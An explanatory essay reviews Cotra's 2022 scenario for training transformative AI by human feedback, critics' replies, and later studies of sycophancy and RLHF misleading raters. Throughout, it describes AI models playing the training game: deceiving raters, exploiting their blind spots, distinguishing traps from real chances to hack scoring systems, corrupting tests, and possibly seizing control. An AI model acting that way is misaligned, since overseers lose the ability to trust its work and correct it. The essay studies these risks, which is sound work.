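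She excluded methods that had not yet been used to train a leading model, even if they looked safer. Baseline training gives feedback on a model's actions and their results, not on its internal computation. It excludes two methods that developers might one day use: analysing a model's network to read its "thoughts", and penalising it for taking a long time to answer, on the theory that lying takes more thought.

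The baseline recipe also excludes advanced forms of debate and amplification, methods in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. The boundary is fuzzy, because WebGPT already let people ask an AI questions, and Cotra expected baseline training to include simple forms of such help. She called these methods "advanced" if they were so strong that a model in training could not find ways to deceive its supervisors. She knew of no strong evidence that such methods were possible.

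Some routes to transformative AI do not use this recipe. A developer might train many small, specialised models and chain them by hand, program the system without any training, or use only automatic rewards.

Despite its name, the recipe included automatic rewards from the start. Cotra expected developers to combine human ratings with signals such as whether a program compiles, and raters might sometimes defer completely to a measured result. She compared this to a boss who judges an employee's performance but relies heavily on sales figures. People would still choose the measure and could overrule it, for example if the model won a game by cheating.

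The emphasis on human feedback also reflects a disagreement among researchers. Many already agreed that purely automatic rewards carried a high risk of producing a model with the wrong aims, but were mostly optimistic about human feedback. Cotra agreed that human feedback was better but argued that the default version was still very dangerous. In the comments, Cotra explained that researchers worried about safety had worked on human feedback anyway because it seemed better than training a model on automatic rewards and waiting for it to become smart enough to be helpful. Methods such as debate also need a working human feedback system to build on.

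She acknowledged that the recipe might not work. The network it needs might be far too large for anyone to afford soon. Developers might be unable to produce tasks and environments that are difficult and varied enough. Or, because of optimisation problems, training might fail to find a capable model even with the right tasks.

### What the recipe assumes about raters

The recipe assumes that human judgments, together with measured results, are good enough to teach a model to do research. The raters don't have to be right about everything, and Cotra assumed they wouldn't be. Random mistakes would tend to average out over many episodes, but she was concerned about systematic ones, which a capable model could learn to predict and exploit.

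When a rater holds a false belief, an honest answer scores worse than a false one. Cotra asked readers to imagine the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the discovery. She thought it would be very surprising if modern engineers had no comparable blind spots. People also tend to neglect rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many people. A model managing a supply chain could therefore look good by making it more efficient day to day, while leaving it less able to cope with a rare but costly shortage.

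To exploit such errors deliberately, Alex needs what Cotra called situational awareness. It has to know that it is a model in training, how it gets its rewards, and what its raters know and believe. Cotra compared it to an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks. GPT-3 had a little of this knowledge but could not use it consistently. Alex would have far more opportunity to learn it, because many of its tasks involve working with people, Magma's staff would want it to understand its role to make it a better assistant, and its research would include designing training methods for models much like itself.

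Cotra called the resulting behaviour "playing the training game". Alex makes its work look as good as possible to the people at Magma, and knowingly disregards what they want whenever that earns more reward. She did not think this would do much direct harm in the laboratory, since students, consultants and advertisers routinely do similar things. She worried about how the same strategy would carry over once Alex had real power.

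### What it assumes about range and length

Magma's engineers make the training tasks varied and demanding enough that narrow tricks do not suffice, so that Alex will cope with the unfamiliar problems that scientists and engineers meet in their daily work. Cotra used text prediction as an example. To predict many kinds of text very accurately, a model has to learn general principles, such as how causes lead to effects and how people behave, which it can then apply elsewhere. Crude statistics about language are enough if the model only has to be fairly good at predicting many kinds of text, and memorisation is enough if it only has to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times*.

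Cotra thought a wide range of difficult reinforcement learning tasks would have a similar effect, especially if many of them required long-range planning and unexpected solutions. Systems trained on a single game seemed to memorise many specific moves and tactics. Alex would instead become a generic scientist, and its copies could specialise later. The "scales far" premise is that such training would reach the level of transformative AI. Cotra said she would not defend this premise in the post.

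The *Appendices* mention tasks that could take many millions of timesteps. In one example, an episode covers a whole scientific investigation, in which Alex looks into an odd phenomenon, generates hypotheses, tests them with experiments, settles on an explanation and writes a paper. If each timestep corresponded to one second of a person's work, a million timesteps would be about 35 eight-hour days. The systems that Cotra cited as precedents for human feedback all worked on far shorter tasks. She noted that developers might find a way to break long episodes into shorter chunks, which might also make the model less likely to seek power.

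Magma might not need such long episodes to make Alex care about distant results. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on LessWrong, expected a company in a hurry to prefer training it could do quickly, which would leave Alex more short-sighted than the people who run Magma. Cotra replied that even if episodes lasted only an hour on average, Magma could immediately give each one a best-guess score and correct it as more information came in. If a customer discovered the bug in the merging program six months later, Magma could lower the reward for that episode and train on it again. Training would therefore favour actions that still look good months afterwards.

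Carl Shulman pointed out in another comment that these corrections undermine a possible safety measure, which is to train a model only on short tasks in the hope that it will have no reason to plot about the distant future. If anyone can edit its past rewards, it does have a reason, because whoever later controls the records also controls how well it scored.

### Better raters

Magma deals with bad behaviour much as companies already did in 2022. Its staff look for examples, change the training data or the scores, retrain Alex and test it on new cases. Cotra expected this to fix nearly every problem that people could understand and test for, such as making prejudiced remarks, encouraging self-harm or accidentally deleting a codebase.

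Better raters would remove some of the rewards for deception. Suppose Alex is talking to someone who believes the Earth is flat. Alex would score well by agreeing if that person rated the conversation, but by being honest if someone better informed did. Magma could repeat this at many levels. In the *Appendices*' caricature, 6th graders judge how honestly Alex talks to 3rd graders, 9th graders judge how it talks to 6th graders, and so on. After enough of this, Alex might learn that a better-informed judge could always be checking, and that being honest is safer.

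Cotra herself had made a stronger case for this approach in her 2021 post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She proposed "sandwiching" experiments, which use a model that is better at some task than one group of people but worse than experts. Researchers would try to help the less capable group train the model as well as the experts could, consulting the experts only to check the result. She argued that if the same tools worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason to expect them to fail as soon as a model became slightly better than the best experts.

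In the *Appendices*, Cotra replied that Alex would understand how the ladder of raters worked and know that it had a top. Magma can hire only so many thoughtful experts, so Alex could behave as though the best of them were always watching and still gain by exploiting the mistakes that even they make. For example, if the raters had been the brightest scholars of the medieval Church, complete honesty would not have been the best policy.

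This reply applies to simply hiring better people. When asked about sandwiching in the comments, Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about it and that her post had deliberately considered naive strategies. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* was more doubtful and compared the problem to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually get a much better contract. People have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. The comparison is a reason to expect slow progress, but it is little evidence of how much AI assistance could help the owner.

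### Justifications and debate

Magma could also require Alex to justify what it does. This is appealing where checking is much easier than discovering. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to verify it line by line, and a physicist who claims to have discovered a new effect can demonstrate it. Cotra agreed that this rule would probably work well in mathematics and physics.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to extend the idea to questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. If the full argument for an answer divides in two at each of 20 levels, it rests on about a million basic claims, too many to check. But an honest debater can point to the faulty branch at each level, so the judge only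 has to follow one path of 20 steps to a claim simple enough to settle. If honest debaters can always do this, lying is a losing strategy.

Cotra doubted that the method would work on the questions that mattered most. In policy, economics and parts of biology, the evidence leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and a decisive study may be impossible or too expensive. Raters can also be wrong about which kinds of argument lead to the truth. The medieval Church, for example, would have judged a justification partly by how well it agreed with scripture. Nobody had shown how to take a question such as whether an action is honest and harmless and break it into claims that everyone would judge correctly.

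In the only systematic experiment on debate that she knew of, people stood in for models, and a dishonest debater could often win by building an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater knew it contained a mistake but couldn't say where. The honest debater then can't choose the faulty branch of the argument to examine, and the judge may check many steps without finding anything wrong.

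Another concern was that learning something might be much easier for a model than explaining it to people. If so, a company that insisted on explanations would need more computation or data than its rivals, and would be under pressure to return to something like the baseline.

### More varied training

The case for variety draws on an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze. The gem was always yellow in training, and when the agent later had to choose, it went for yellow objects instead of gems. If the gems had come in many colours, their shape would have been the most obvious thing they had in common. Variety among raters might help in the same way. If only one kind of person gave feedback, such as Magma's software engineers, Alex could learn to exploit the gaps in their knowledge. The biases of raters with many backgrounds and opinions might cancel out,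 leaving honesty as the only approach that always does well. Magma could also add variety artificially, for instance by having a Republican score Alex's conversations with a Democrat.

Cotra accepted that this would make Alex less sure who was judging it, and so perhaps less manipulative. But Alex could still pick up clues about the rater, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone. It would also still know that it was in training. She thought variety could even make matters worse. A model that sees a narrow range of situations can do well by following simple rules, and very careful engineers might make "be honest" the best rule. In a very varied curriculum full of trick episodes, a model does better by working out how to get the highest score in each episode.

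In adversarial training, a related remedy, developers set traps for the model. Magma might give Alex an apparent chance to hack the website where raters enter their scores, then penalise it for trying and reward it for checking with a person. This should deter Alex from many crimes it could have got away with, because it can't always tell a trap from a real opportunity. Cotra objected that Magma can only build traps its staff understand. If Alex finds a security flaw by using knowledge of computer hardware that it is fairly sure no person has, it can be confident that the opportunity is real.

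### Whether honesty could win anyway

Cotra's arguments about the remedies have the same structure. A model that plays the training game can behave honestly when honesty earns the most reward and do something else when it doesn't. Over a whole training run, it should therefore earn at least as much reward as a model that is always honest. They earn the same reward only if Magma removes every situation in which Alex could recognise that dishonesty would earn more. This assumes that Alex is good at judging when it can get away with dishonesty. A model that often misjudged this and got caught could earn less than an honest one, so the argument is much stronger for a highly capable model than for the systems of 2022.

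Even if dishonesty would increase a model's reward, training might not produce it. The *Appendices* discuss the possibility that honesty comes more naturally to a model, since a liar has to keep track of one set of beliefs while presenting another. Alex might also learn an aversion to cheating early on, while it is too clumsy to get away with cheating, and keep the aversion later, just as most children who learn not to steal grow into adults who don't look for chances to. Cotra did not think such habits would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also thought the comparison with a child was wrong, because Alex would already know a great deal about people and machine learning before reinforcement learning began.

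Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, questioned the idea that training on rewards produces a model that wants reward. He pointed out that neuroscientists know direct brain stimulation can produce intense reward, but they do not do this to themselves. Cotra answered that she was agnostic about what the model would value, but that among capable models that understand their situation, training selects those that work out how to score well, whatever their reasons. Turner was not persuaded that training would do this unless the model already wanted reward. Cotra also conceded to another commenter that less naive safety efforts would narrow the gap in reward between honest and dishonest strategies. She said that this, together with progress in understanding a model's internal workings, might be enough for training to favour honesty overall.

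Cotra described the kind of evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would take a model that can recognise the colour red and reward it whenever it approaches a red object. Before training, they would predict that it will approach purple objects instead, because training produces that behaviour more naturally. If they made many such predictions in different areas and were right, she would take them much more seriously when they predicted that training would produce an honest model even though dishonesty earned more reward. She expected most people, including optimists, to find such results very hard to produce.

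Given her three premises, Cotra concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not. She reasoned that once many copies of Alex were doing research faster than people could follow, seizing control would serve almost any aim better than continuing to please the raters. She was not certain, and thought companies might prevent a takeover with measures aimed specifically at that risk.

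## Why forecasters took the recipe seriously in 2022, and who doubted it

In July 2022, Cotra thought that someone could plausibly develop transformative AI within 15 to 30 years, and that there was a more than 5% chance of it arriving within ten. If it arrived within a few years, her natural guess was that developers would have trained it with this recipe, provided that nothing unforeseen happened and they saw no reason to attempt something harder. She said that she would not defend the premise that the recipe scales far, but called it plausible enough to be worth examining.

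She never gave a probability that the recipe would produce transformative AI. Someone could accept everything she wrote and still think that outcome unlikely. For example, if transformative AI had a 6% chance of arriving within ten years, and the recipe produced it in half of those cases, the recipe would have a 3% chance of succeeding in that time.

The recipe is more plausible if transformative AI arrives early, mostly because a company with only a few years can't count on methods that nobody has invented. Over several decades, researchers could invent better methods, and companies could keep training their models on work done for customers. Cotra expected this slower path. Human judgments and measured results would still provide feedback, but no single training run would turn an untrained network into a fully trained AI scientist.

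### Existing methods and the missing pieces

The recipe's main attraction was that it needed no new ideas. Developers lacked only harder and more varied tasks, better data, a suitable network and money. Training the model in Cotra's story would be an enormous project, but engineers would already know how to do each part.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because the parts had not all worked together. DeepMind's StarCraft system trained on human games and then by reinforcement learning. Its matches lasted many minutes, but it played only one game, and the game software determined the winner. Among the systems trained on human ratings, the general assistants had episodes only one reply long, and reinforcement learning had improved WebGPT little. Nobody knew whether the remaining work was only engineering or included an unsolved research problem.

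The cost of the human labour is easier to estimate. WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers to a question that a person could research in about fifteen. If judging always takes two-thirds as long as doing the work, each comparison for a scientific investigation lasting 35 working days would take about 190 hours. A dataset as large as WebGPT's, with 21,500 comparisons, would take four million hours, which is a year's work for 2,000 people and would cost $200 million at $50 an hour.

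A large technology company could have paid that in 2022. But the money would buy only one set of comparisons for one kind of task, and the recipe requires many kinds. It would also be hard to find 2,000 people who could judge original research and were willing to do it full-time for a year. The view that only money is missing looks much more plausible for tasks that take an hour or a day. At the same ratio, 21,500 comparisons of day-long tasks would cost less than $6 million.

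### Evidence from language models

Language models gave forecasters a reason to expect that varied training would produce general skill. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had learned only to predict text, yet they could respond fairly sensibly to instructions and situations they had never encountered. Cotra expected varied reinforcement learning tasks to have a similar effect.

An obvious weakness in the comparison is that reinforcement learning requires somebody to build each task, and the model may get only one score after thousands of actions. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, and the internet supplied the text almost free. The systems that played Dota 2 and StarCraft had arguably memorised many of their moves, which Cotra attributed to their extracting statistics from far more games than any person could play. No one had yet trained a system on a wide enough range of difficult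 tasks to show whether variety would prevent such memorisation.

Many researchers also had a more general reason for optimism, which was that neural networks kept working better than theory suggested they should. Cotra gave three examples:

- Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small amount in whatever direction improves performance. On most realistic problems, this might be expected to get stuck at a mediocre solution that no small change improves. In practice it usually finds good ones.
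- A network with more parameters than training examples might be expected to memorise the examples and fail on new ones. In experiments on "double descent", performance on new examples got worse as networks grew, then got better again as they grew further.
- A model trained on one range of data might be expected to fail outside it. Language models trained on broad collections of text do reasonably well on other tasks, and larger ones do better.

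She discussed these examples because optimists used them to argue that training would produce well-behaved models, which she didn't accept. She thought the record showed that gradient descent is surprisingly good at producing models that score highly, and that a high score differs from good behaviour whenever raters make mistakes. Her reading still helps the case that the recipe would produce capable models, because that case depends on whether training can find a model that scores highly on very difficult tasks.

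This record of past surprises gives some reason to distrust a theoretical argument that the recipe must fail. But the surprises came mostly from prediction and from tasks with plentiful data, so the record provides little evidence about how much data a model would need to learn to run an experiment.

### Commercial reasons to try it

Companies had good reasons to try the recipe, whatever its chance of success. Cotra wrote that several major AI companies were already scaling up models trained in roughly this way, and that she knew of a growing number of executives and researchers who thought something like it could work soon. Some researchers she had spoken to thought her simple scenario was much more likely and much less dangerous than she did.

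The recipe also seemed able to fix the everyday bad behaviour that would put customers off. A company could therefore release a product without first solving the harder problem of a model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check. Cotra also expected that if enormously powerful systems were possible, somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build them, and that everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first.

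These are strong reasons to expect companies to use the recipe, but they would hold even if it never led to transformative AI. A method can produce a profitable assistant and then stop improving. The evidence about what researchers believed was also informal, since it came from Cotra's conversations. She worked among people who took the possibility of early transformative AI unusually seriously.

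### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the recipe as a premise for planning. In 2022 he began a series of posts using a method he called nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. This assumption lets forecasters reason about existing companies and training methods instead of guessing at those of 2050.

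Nearcasting does not require believing that transformative AI is near. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance that it would arrive by 2036 at more than 10%, by 2060 at about 50%, and by 2100 at about two-thirds. In his nearcast, however, Magma has good reason to think that it can use the recipe to build transformative AI within a year.

He kept the mixture of rewards that Cotra had described. Magma reinforces whatever looks like good behaviour to a "supervisor", his word for the whole scoring system, which can combine human judgment with automated measures. In his example, a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. Magma then uses tests and human reviewers to check whether the program works, is easy to read and has no unwanted effects.

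The choice of recipe shaped Karnofsky's advice. A model might write a program that secretly corrupts the testing software to make its own results look better, and if the supervisor misses this, training reinforces the behaviour. He therefore concentrated on making scoring more accurate, for example by using other AI systems to look for hidden faults and by penalising hard-to-detect misbehaviour especially heavily. He also considered training models on artificial situations in which they seem to have a chance to take control. These measures make most sense if reinforcement learning produces the model's abilities, and a company that reached transformative AI by chaining together many narrow programs would have different problems.

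Karnofsky concluded that the risk from misaligned AI was serious but not inevitable. Two writers who extended his analysis estimated the chance that Magma, the imagined AI company, would avoid an AI-caused existential catastrophe. One put it at 25% and the other at 56%, although both assumed the same training method. Neither estimate includes the chance that the recipe works, and the writers left the likelihood of the nearcast's assumptions for further research. They also worried that readers would take stories like this too seriously, since any particular one is unlikely to come true.

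### The recipe as a shared assumption

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann made very similar assumptions in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of intellectual tasks. They assumed that developers would pretrain one large network and then train it by reinforcement learning on many kinds of computer-based work, with a reward learned from human feedback. They used these assumptions to explain how a model might learn to deceive its raters and pursue goals its developers never intended. They expected much of the analysis to apply to related training methods.

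Other analyses also built on the recipe. A post *analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* quotes Cotra's definition and uses the recipe and her assumption of a modest safety effort to infer what features its imagined AI would have.

These writers were not independent forecasters who had arrived at the same prediction. Karnofsky took the recipe directly from Cotra and discussed his analysis with her. Ngo and colleagues needed a concrete training process to make their argument precise, and the recipe resembled the best methods of the day. Their agreement shows that people working on AI risk found the recipe a credible example, but not that they expected it to work.

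| Writer | Forecast about timing | Assumption made for the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | More than a 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years | One company trains one model, and the recipe scales far |
| Karnofsky | More than a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060 | A company is within a year of transformative AI and will use the recipe |
| Ngo, Chan and Mindermann | AGI may surpass people at many important tasks in the coming decades | Developers pretrain one network, then train it with human feedback on many computer tasks |

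Some readers accepted that the recipe could produce a successful model but disagreed with Cotra about how that model would behave. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Cotra's post also appeared, thought its behaviour would be much harder to predict than she suggested. The commenter's rough guess was a 30% chance that the model's behaviour would be basically fine, 30% that it would be unstable and sometimes seriously harmful, 30% that it would be unstable and sometimes catastrophic, and 10% that it would settle into some kind of catastrophic behaviour. The commenter read Cotra as giving the last case a probability of more than half.

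### A near-zero estimate

Another commenter in the same discussion, a machine learning PhD student at Cambridge, attacked the premise most directly, putting the chance of the recipe producing the required abilities at approximately zero. The student took the requirements from an earlier post by Karnofsky on what he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Such a system has to read papers, find gaps in them, choose a problem, think of hypotheses, design experiments, decide which are worth doing, carry them out, choose between the hypotheses, write a paper and judge how good it is.

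The student agreed that the recipe could automate parts of this, such as drafting papers or controlling a laboratory robot in a restricted setting. The result would be a research assistant, whereas Cotra's model had to do the whole job by itself. The assistant might make some research more efficient, as DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold had, but people would still have to decide which ideas were good.

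Five of the steps looked especially hard: thinking of hypotheses, designing experiments, judging the experiments, choosing a hypothesis in light of the results, and judging the paper. The student suspected that these were "general-intelligence-complete", meaning that only a system with general intelligence could do any of them well. Cotra would mostly have agreed about how demanding the target was, since she accepted that one could reasonably call her imagined model an AGI. They disagreed about whether existing training methods could reach that target.

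The student gave three reasons for doubt. People find it hard to give good feedback on this kind of work. Rewards are sparse, because a model may take many actions before it gets feedback on whether any were useful. Episodes can also be extremely long. Human feedback had worked in narrow settings, with short episodes and frequent, accurate scores. The student also cited research on ReQueST, a method in which people rate simulated behaviour, as evidence that performance drops quickly when feedback becomes sparse.

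A model might spend three months testing a drug target and find nothing. A rater who sees only the result can't tell whether the model chose a bad target, designed the wrong experiment or made a sensible bet that failed. Scoring the plan at the start gives much faster feedback, but it teaches the model to propose whatever the rater finds promising. If experts are poor at predicting which ideas will succeed, training on their predictions won't make the model much better at it than they are.

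The early language projects fit this objection well, since their episodes were short and raters still often disagreed about them. Cotra had suggested ways to handle long episodes, such as correcting a provisional score later, but nobody had shown that these would work for research.

### Past surprises and easily checked work

Xander123, who replied to the student, thought the evidence was too weak to justify an estimate near zero. The evidence was mostly an expectation that hard tasks would stay hard as models grew, and such expectations are easy to get wrong. Some fields might well have both long episodes and inaccurate human judgment, but in others, such as mathematics, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

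This reply identifies a real gap in the objection, because sparse feedback and unreliable feedback are separate problems. A difficult proof may take a very long time to find, but if a computer can check it, the score is correct and takes almost no effort to produce. A developer can then let a model make a million attempts and reinforce the few that succeed. But the reply doesn't apply to much of science. No quick check can establish whether a hypothesis about ageing is worth five years of work, and even in mathematics, checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is interesting.

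It also matters which work has to be automated first. The student argued about a system that could do all of science. A month after describing the recipe, Cotra lowered her own bar to automating most of AI research, where much of the work is programming and a developer can run the result.

Another commenter defended the recipe by pointing to the history of language models. Researchers had introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, only in 2017. At that time, one could have listed many tasks that language models couldn't do and concluded that those tasks would require fundamental breakthroughs. By 2022, larger models could do many of them.

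The student replied that this kind of reasoning would rule out the need for a breakthrough in any field at any time, which can't be right. The student also argued that the comparison made human feedback look too promising. The original transformer paper had tested a small model and a large one, and the large one did much better, an early sign that size would help. Early work on human feedback showed no equally obvious way to overcome sparse rewards and long episodes by scaling up.

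The second answer is better, though it overlooks some evidence. Larger models trained on feedback wrote better summaries, and feedback training on many kinds of request seemed to help a little with unfamiliar ones. Neither result involved long episodes, so the student's point about long episodes still holds. The other commenter then took the more modest position that breakthroughs might or might not be needed, and that if they came, they might not change Cotra's general picture much.

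That seems a fair reading of the evidence available in 2022. The student had described serious obstacles but had not shown that scaling couldn't overcome them, and an estimate near zero requires evidence almost that strong. The replies contained reasons to be uncertain but no positive case that the recipe would work.

### What most researchers thought

The student also said that most machine learning researchers shared this view, including academics at all levels and some people at DeepMind and Google Brain. A commenter who worked at OpenAI had never met a researcher who held it. Neither knew a representative sample of researchers. The commenter acknowledged this, and the student pointed out that a company that had bet heavily on scaling would attract people who believed in it.

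The research group AI Impacts gathered a broader range of views that same summer for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, responded. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2164. The two questions sound almost equivalent, so a gap of a century suggests that the researchers' opinions on timing were not very firm.

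The survey did not ask about the recipe, but the student argued indirectly from earlier surveys that most researchers must have thought existing methods were not enough. The student reasoned that if they were enough, transformative AI would probably arrive within ten years, yet most researchers did not expect human-level AI within ten or twenty years.

The 2059 date supports the second step but not an estimate near zero, because a forecast with a distant midpoint can still leave a substantial chance of early arrival. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 37 years would imply about a 17% chance within the first ten (1 − 0.5^(10/37)). But a researcher who expected several slow breakthroughs would put less probability on the early years. The survey's target was also harder than Cotra's in one respect, because it covered every task, including physical work, while her model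 only had to do what a scientist can do at a computer.

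## How reliable raters proved to be, 2022 to 2026

The Cambridge student had doubted that people could give good feedback on difficult work, and Cotra had expected even useful ratings to contain systematic errors. Researchers have since measured how often raters make mistakes and how those mistakes affect the trained models, though mostly on tasks far easier than scientific research. Over the same years, developers began using other models for some of the rating.

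### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Cotra had expected flattery to work on almost any rater. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants gave warmer comments on a poem or an argument if the user claimed to have written it. When a user responded to an answer with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but the researchers also examined whether raters' choices contributed to the sycophancy, and that part of the work is less dated.

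"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that crowdworkers produced for Anthropic's 2022 assistant. GPT-4 labelled how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the worker's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and the workers also tended to prefer truthful replies.

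In those conversations the rater was also the user, so a flattering reply flattered the person scoring it. Sharma and colleagues separated the two roles in another experiment, in which crowdworkers compared two replies to someone who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. One reply corrected the mistake and explained it. The other, which the researchers had picked as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, agreed with it. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

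This second experiment comes closer to another of Cotra's predictions, in the *Appendices*, that models would give answers that seem good rather than answers that are good. Neither experiment shows a model working out what its raters believe and deliberately exploiting it. Some but not all kinds of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 was trained on the reward model, and the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

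### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

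OpenAI's usual checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

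This episode fits Cotra's prediction about flattery well. Users' approval became part of the reward, and the model became more agreeable than was good for them. A model that was good at playing the training game would have fooled everyone, but experienced testers noticed that something seemed off before the release, and the problem was obvious within days. The quick repair also fits her expectation that companies would fix bad behaviour that people could understand and test for. The evidence about the cause is weaker. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separates the effect of users' approval from that of the other changes.

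### How much of the fault lies with raters

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human ratings are only part of the explanation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They therefore used a model to grade the replies in three collections of human comparisons on how agreeable each reply was, and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then calculated how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

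Raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's crowdworker data and by 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. The gap was 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used raters from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right, but the three datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When a user made a false claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This gives some support to the idea that a wider range of raters would help, although the three projects also differed in their questions and instructions.

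In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the copies that developers had released after each stage. After imitation training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

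Despite this result, the small models may still have picked up raters' preferences indirectly, because larger models trained on preferences had written much of the imitation data. Yang and colleagues say they could not trace this influence because the developers of leading models keep their detailed training recipes private. They also found that the preferred replies in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, judging by the activity the replies produced inside the models.

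### Wrong answers that look right

Raters who dislike flattery can still miss mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary feedback training makes mistakes harder to notice, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

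The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, for the reading task and gave them three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged the output of each model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced it.

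People approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the work was hardly any more correct. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
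| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the student's first test, though it passed 58% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain the result.

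Time pressure explains some of the errors but perhaps not all, since the people whose judgments trained the first reward model in the table had no time limit. The important factor was the difference between what was rewarded and what was correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less.

This is the best experimental evidence for Cotra's claim that training on human approval can favour work that merely looks good, but it is a limited test of her whole argument. The programming reward was a stand-in for human judgment, chosen because the students tended to write a couple of simple tests per program. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and nothing in the experiment shows that they understood their raters or meant to deceive them. In one way that makes the result more worrying, because a model apparently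 doesn't need situational awareness to learn this behaviour. A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity did no better than chance on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on one that researchers had deliberately sabotaged.

### Feedback from written principles

Developers responded to unreliable ratings partly by asking for fewer of them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced human judgments of harmfulness with a model's judgments, guided by 16 short principles. They were responding to an earlier rating error. Crowdworkers had rewarded the company's previous assistant for evasive replies to sensitive questions, so it often refused to discuss them.

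The method begins with a model trained only to be helpful. If asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it might name a suitable app. The researchers then ask it to criticise its reply using one of the principles, chosen at random, and to rewrite the reply accordingly. They repeat this up to four times, then train a model to imitate the revised replies.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the newly trained model writes two replies, A and B, to each harmful request. A separate model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to A and B become the label. If it gives A 70%, the reward model learns to predict a 70% preference for A rather than 100%, and the researchers found that these softer labels worked much better. The rest of training proceeds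 as in ordinary RLHF.

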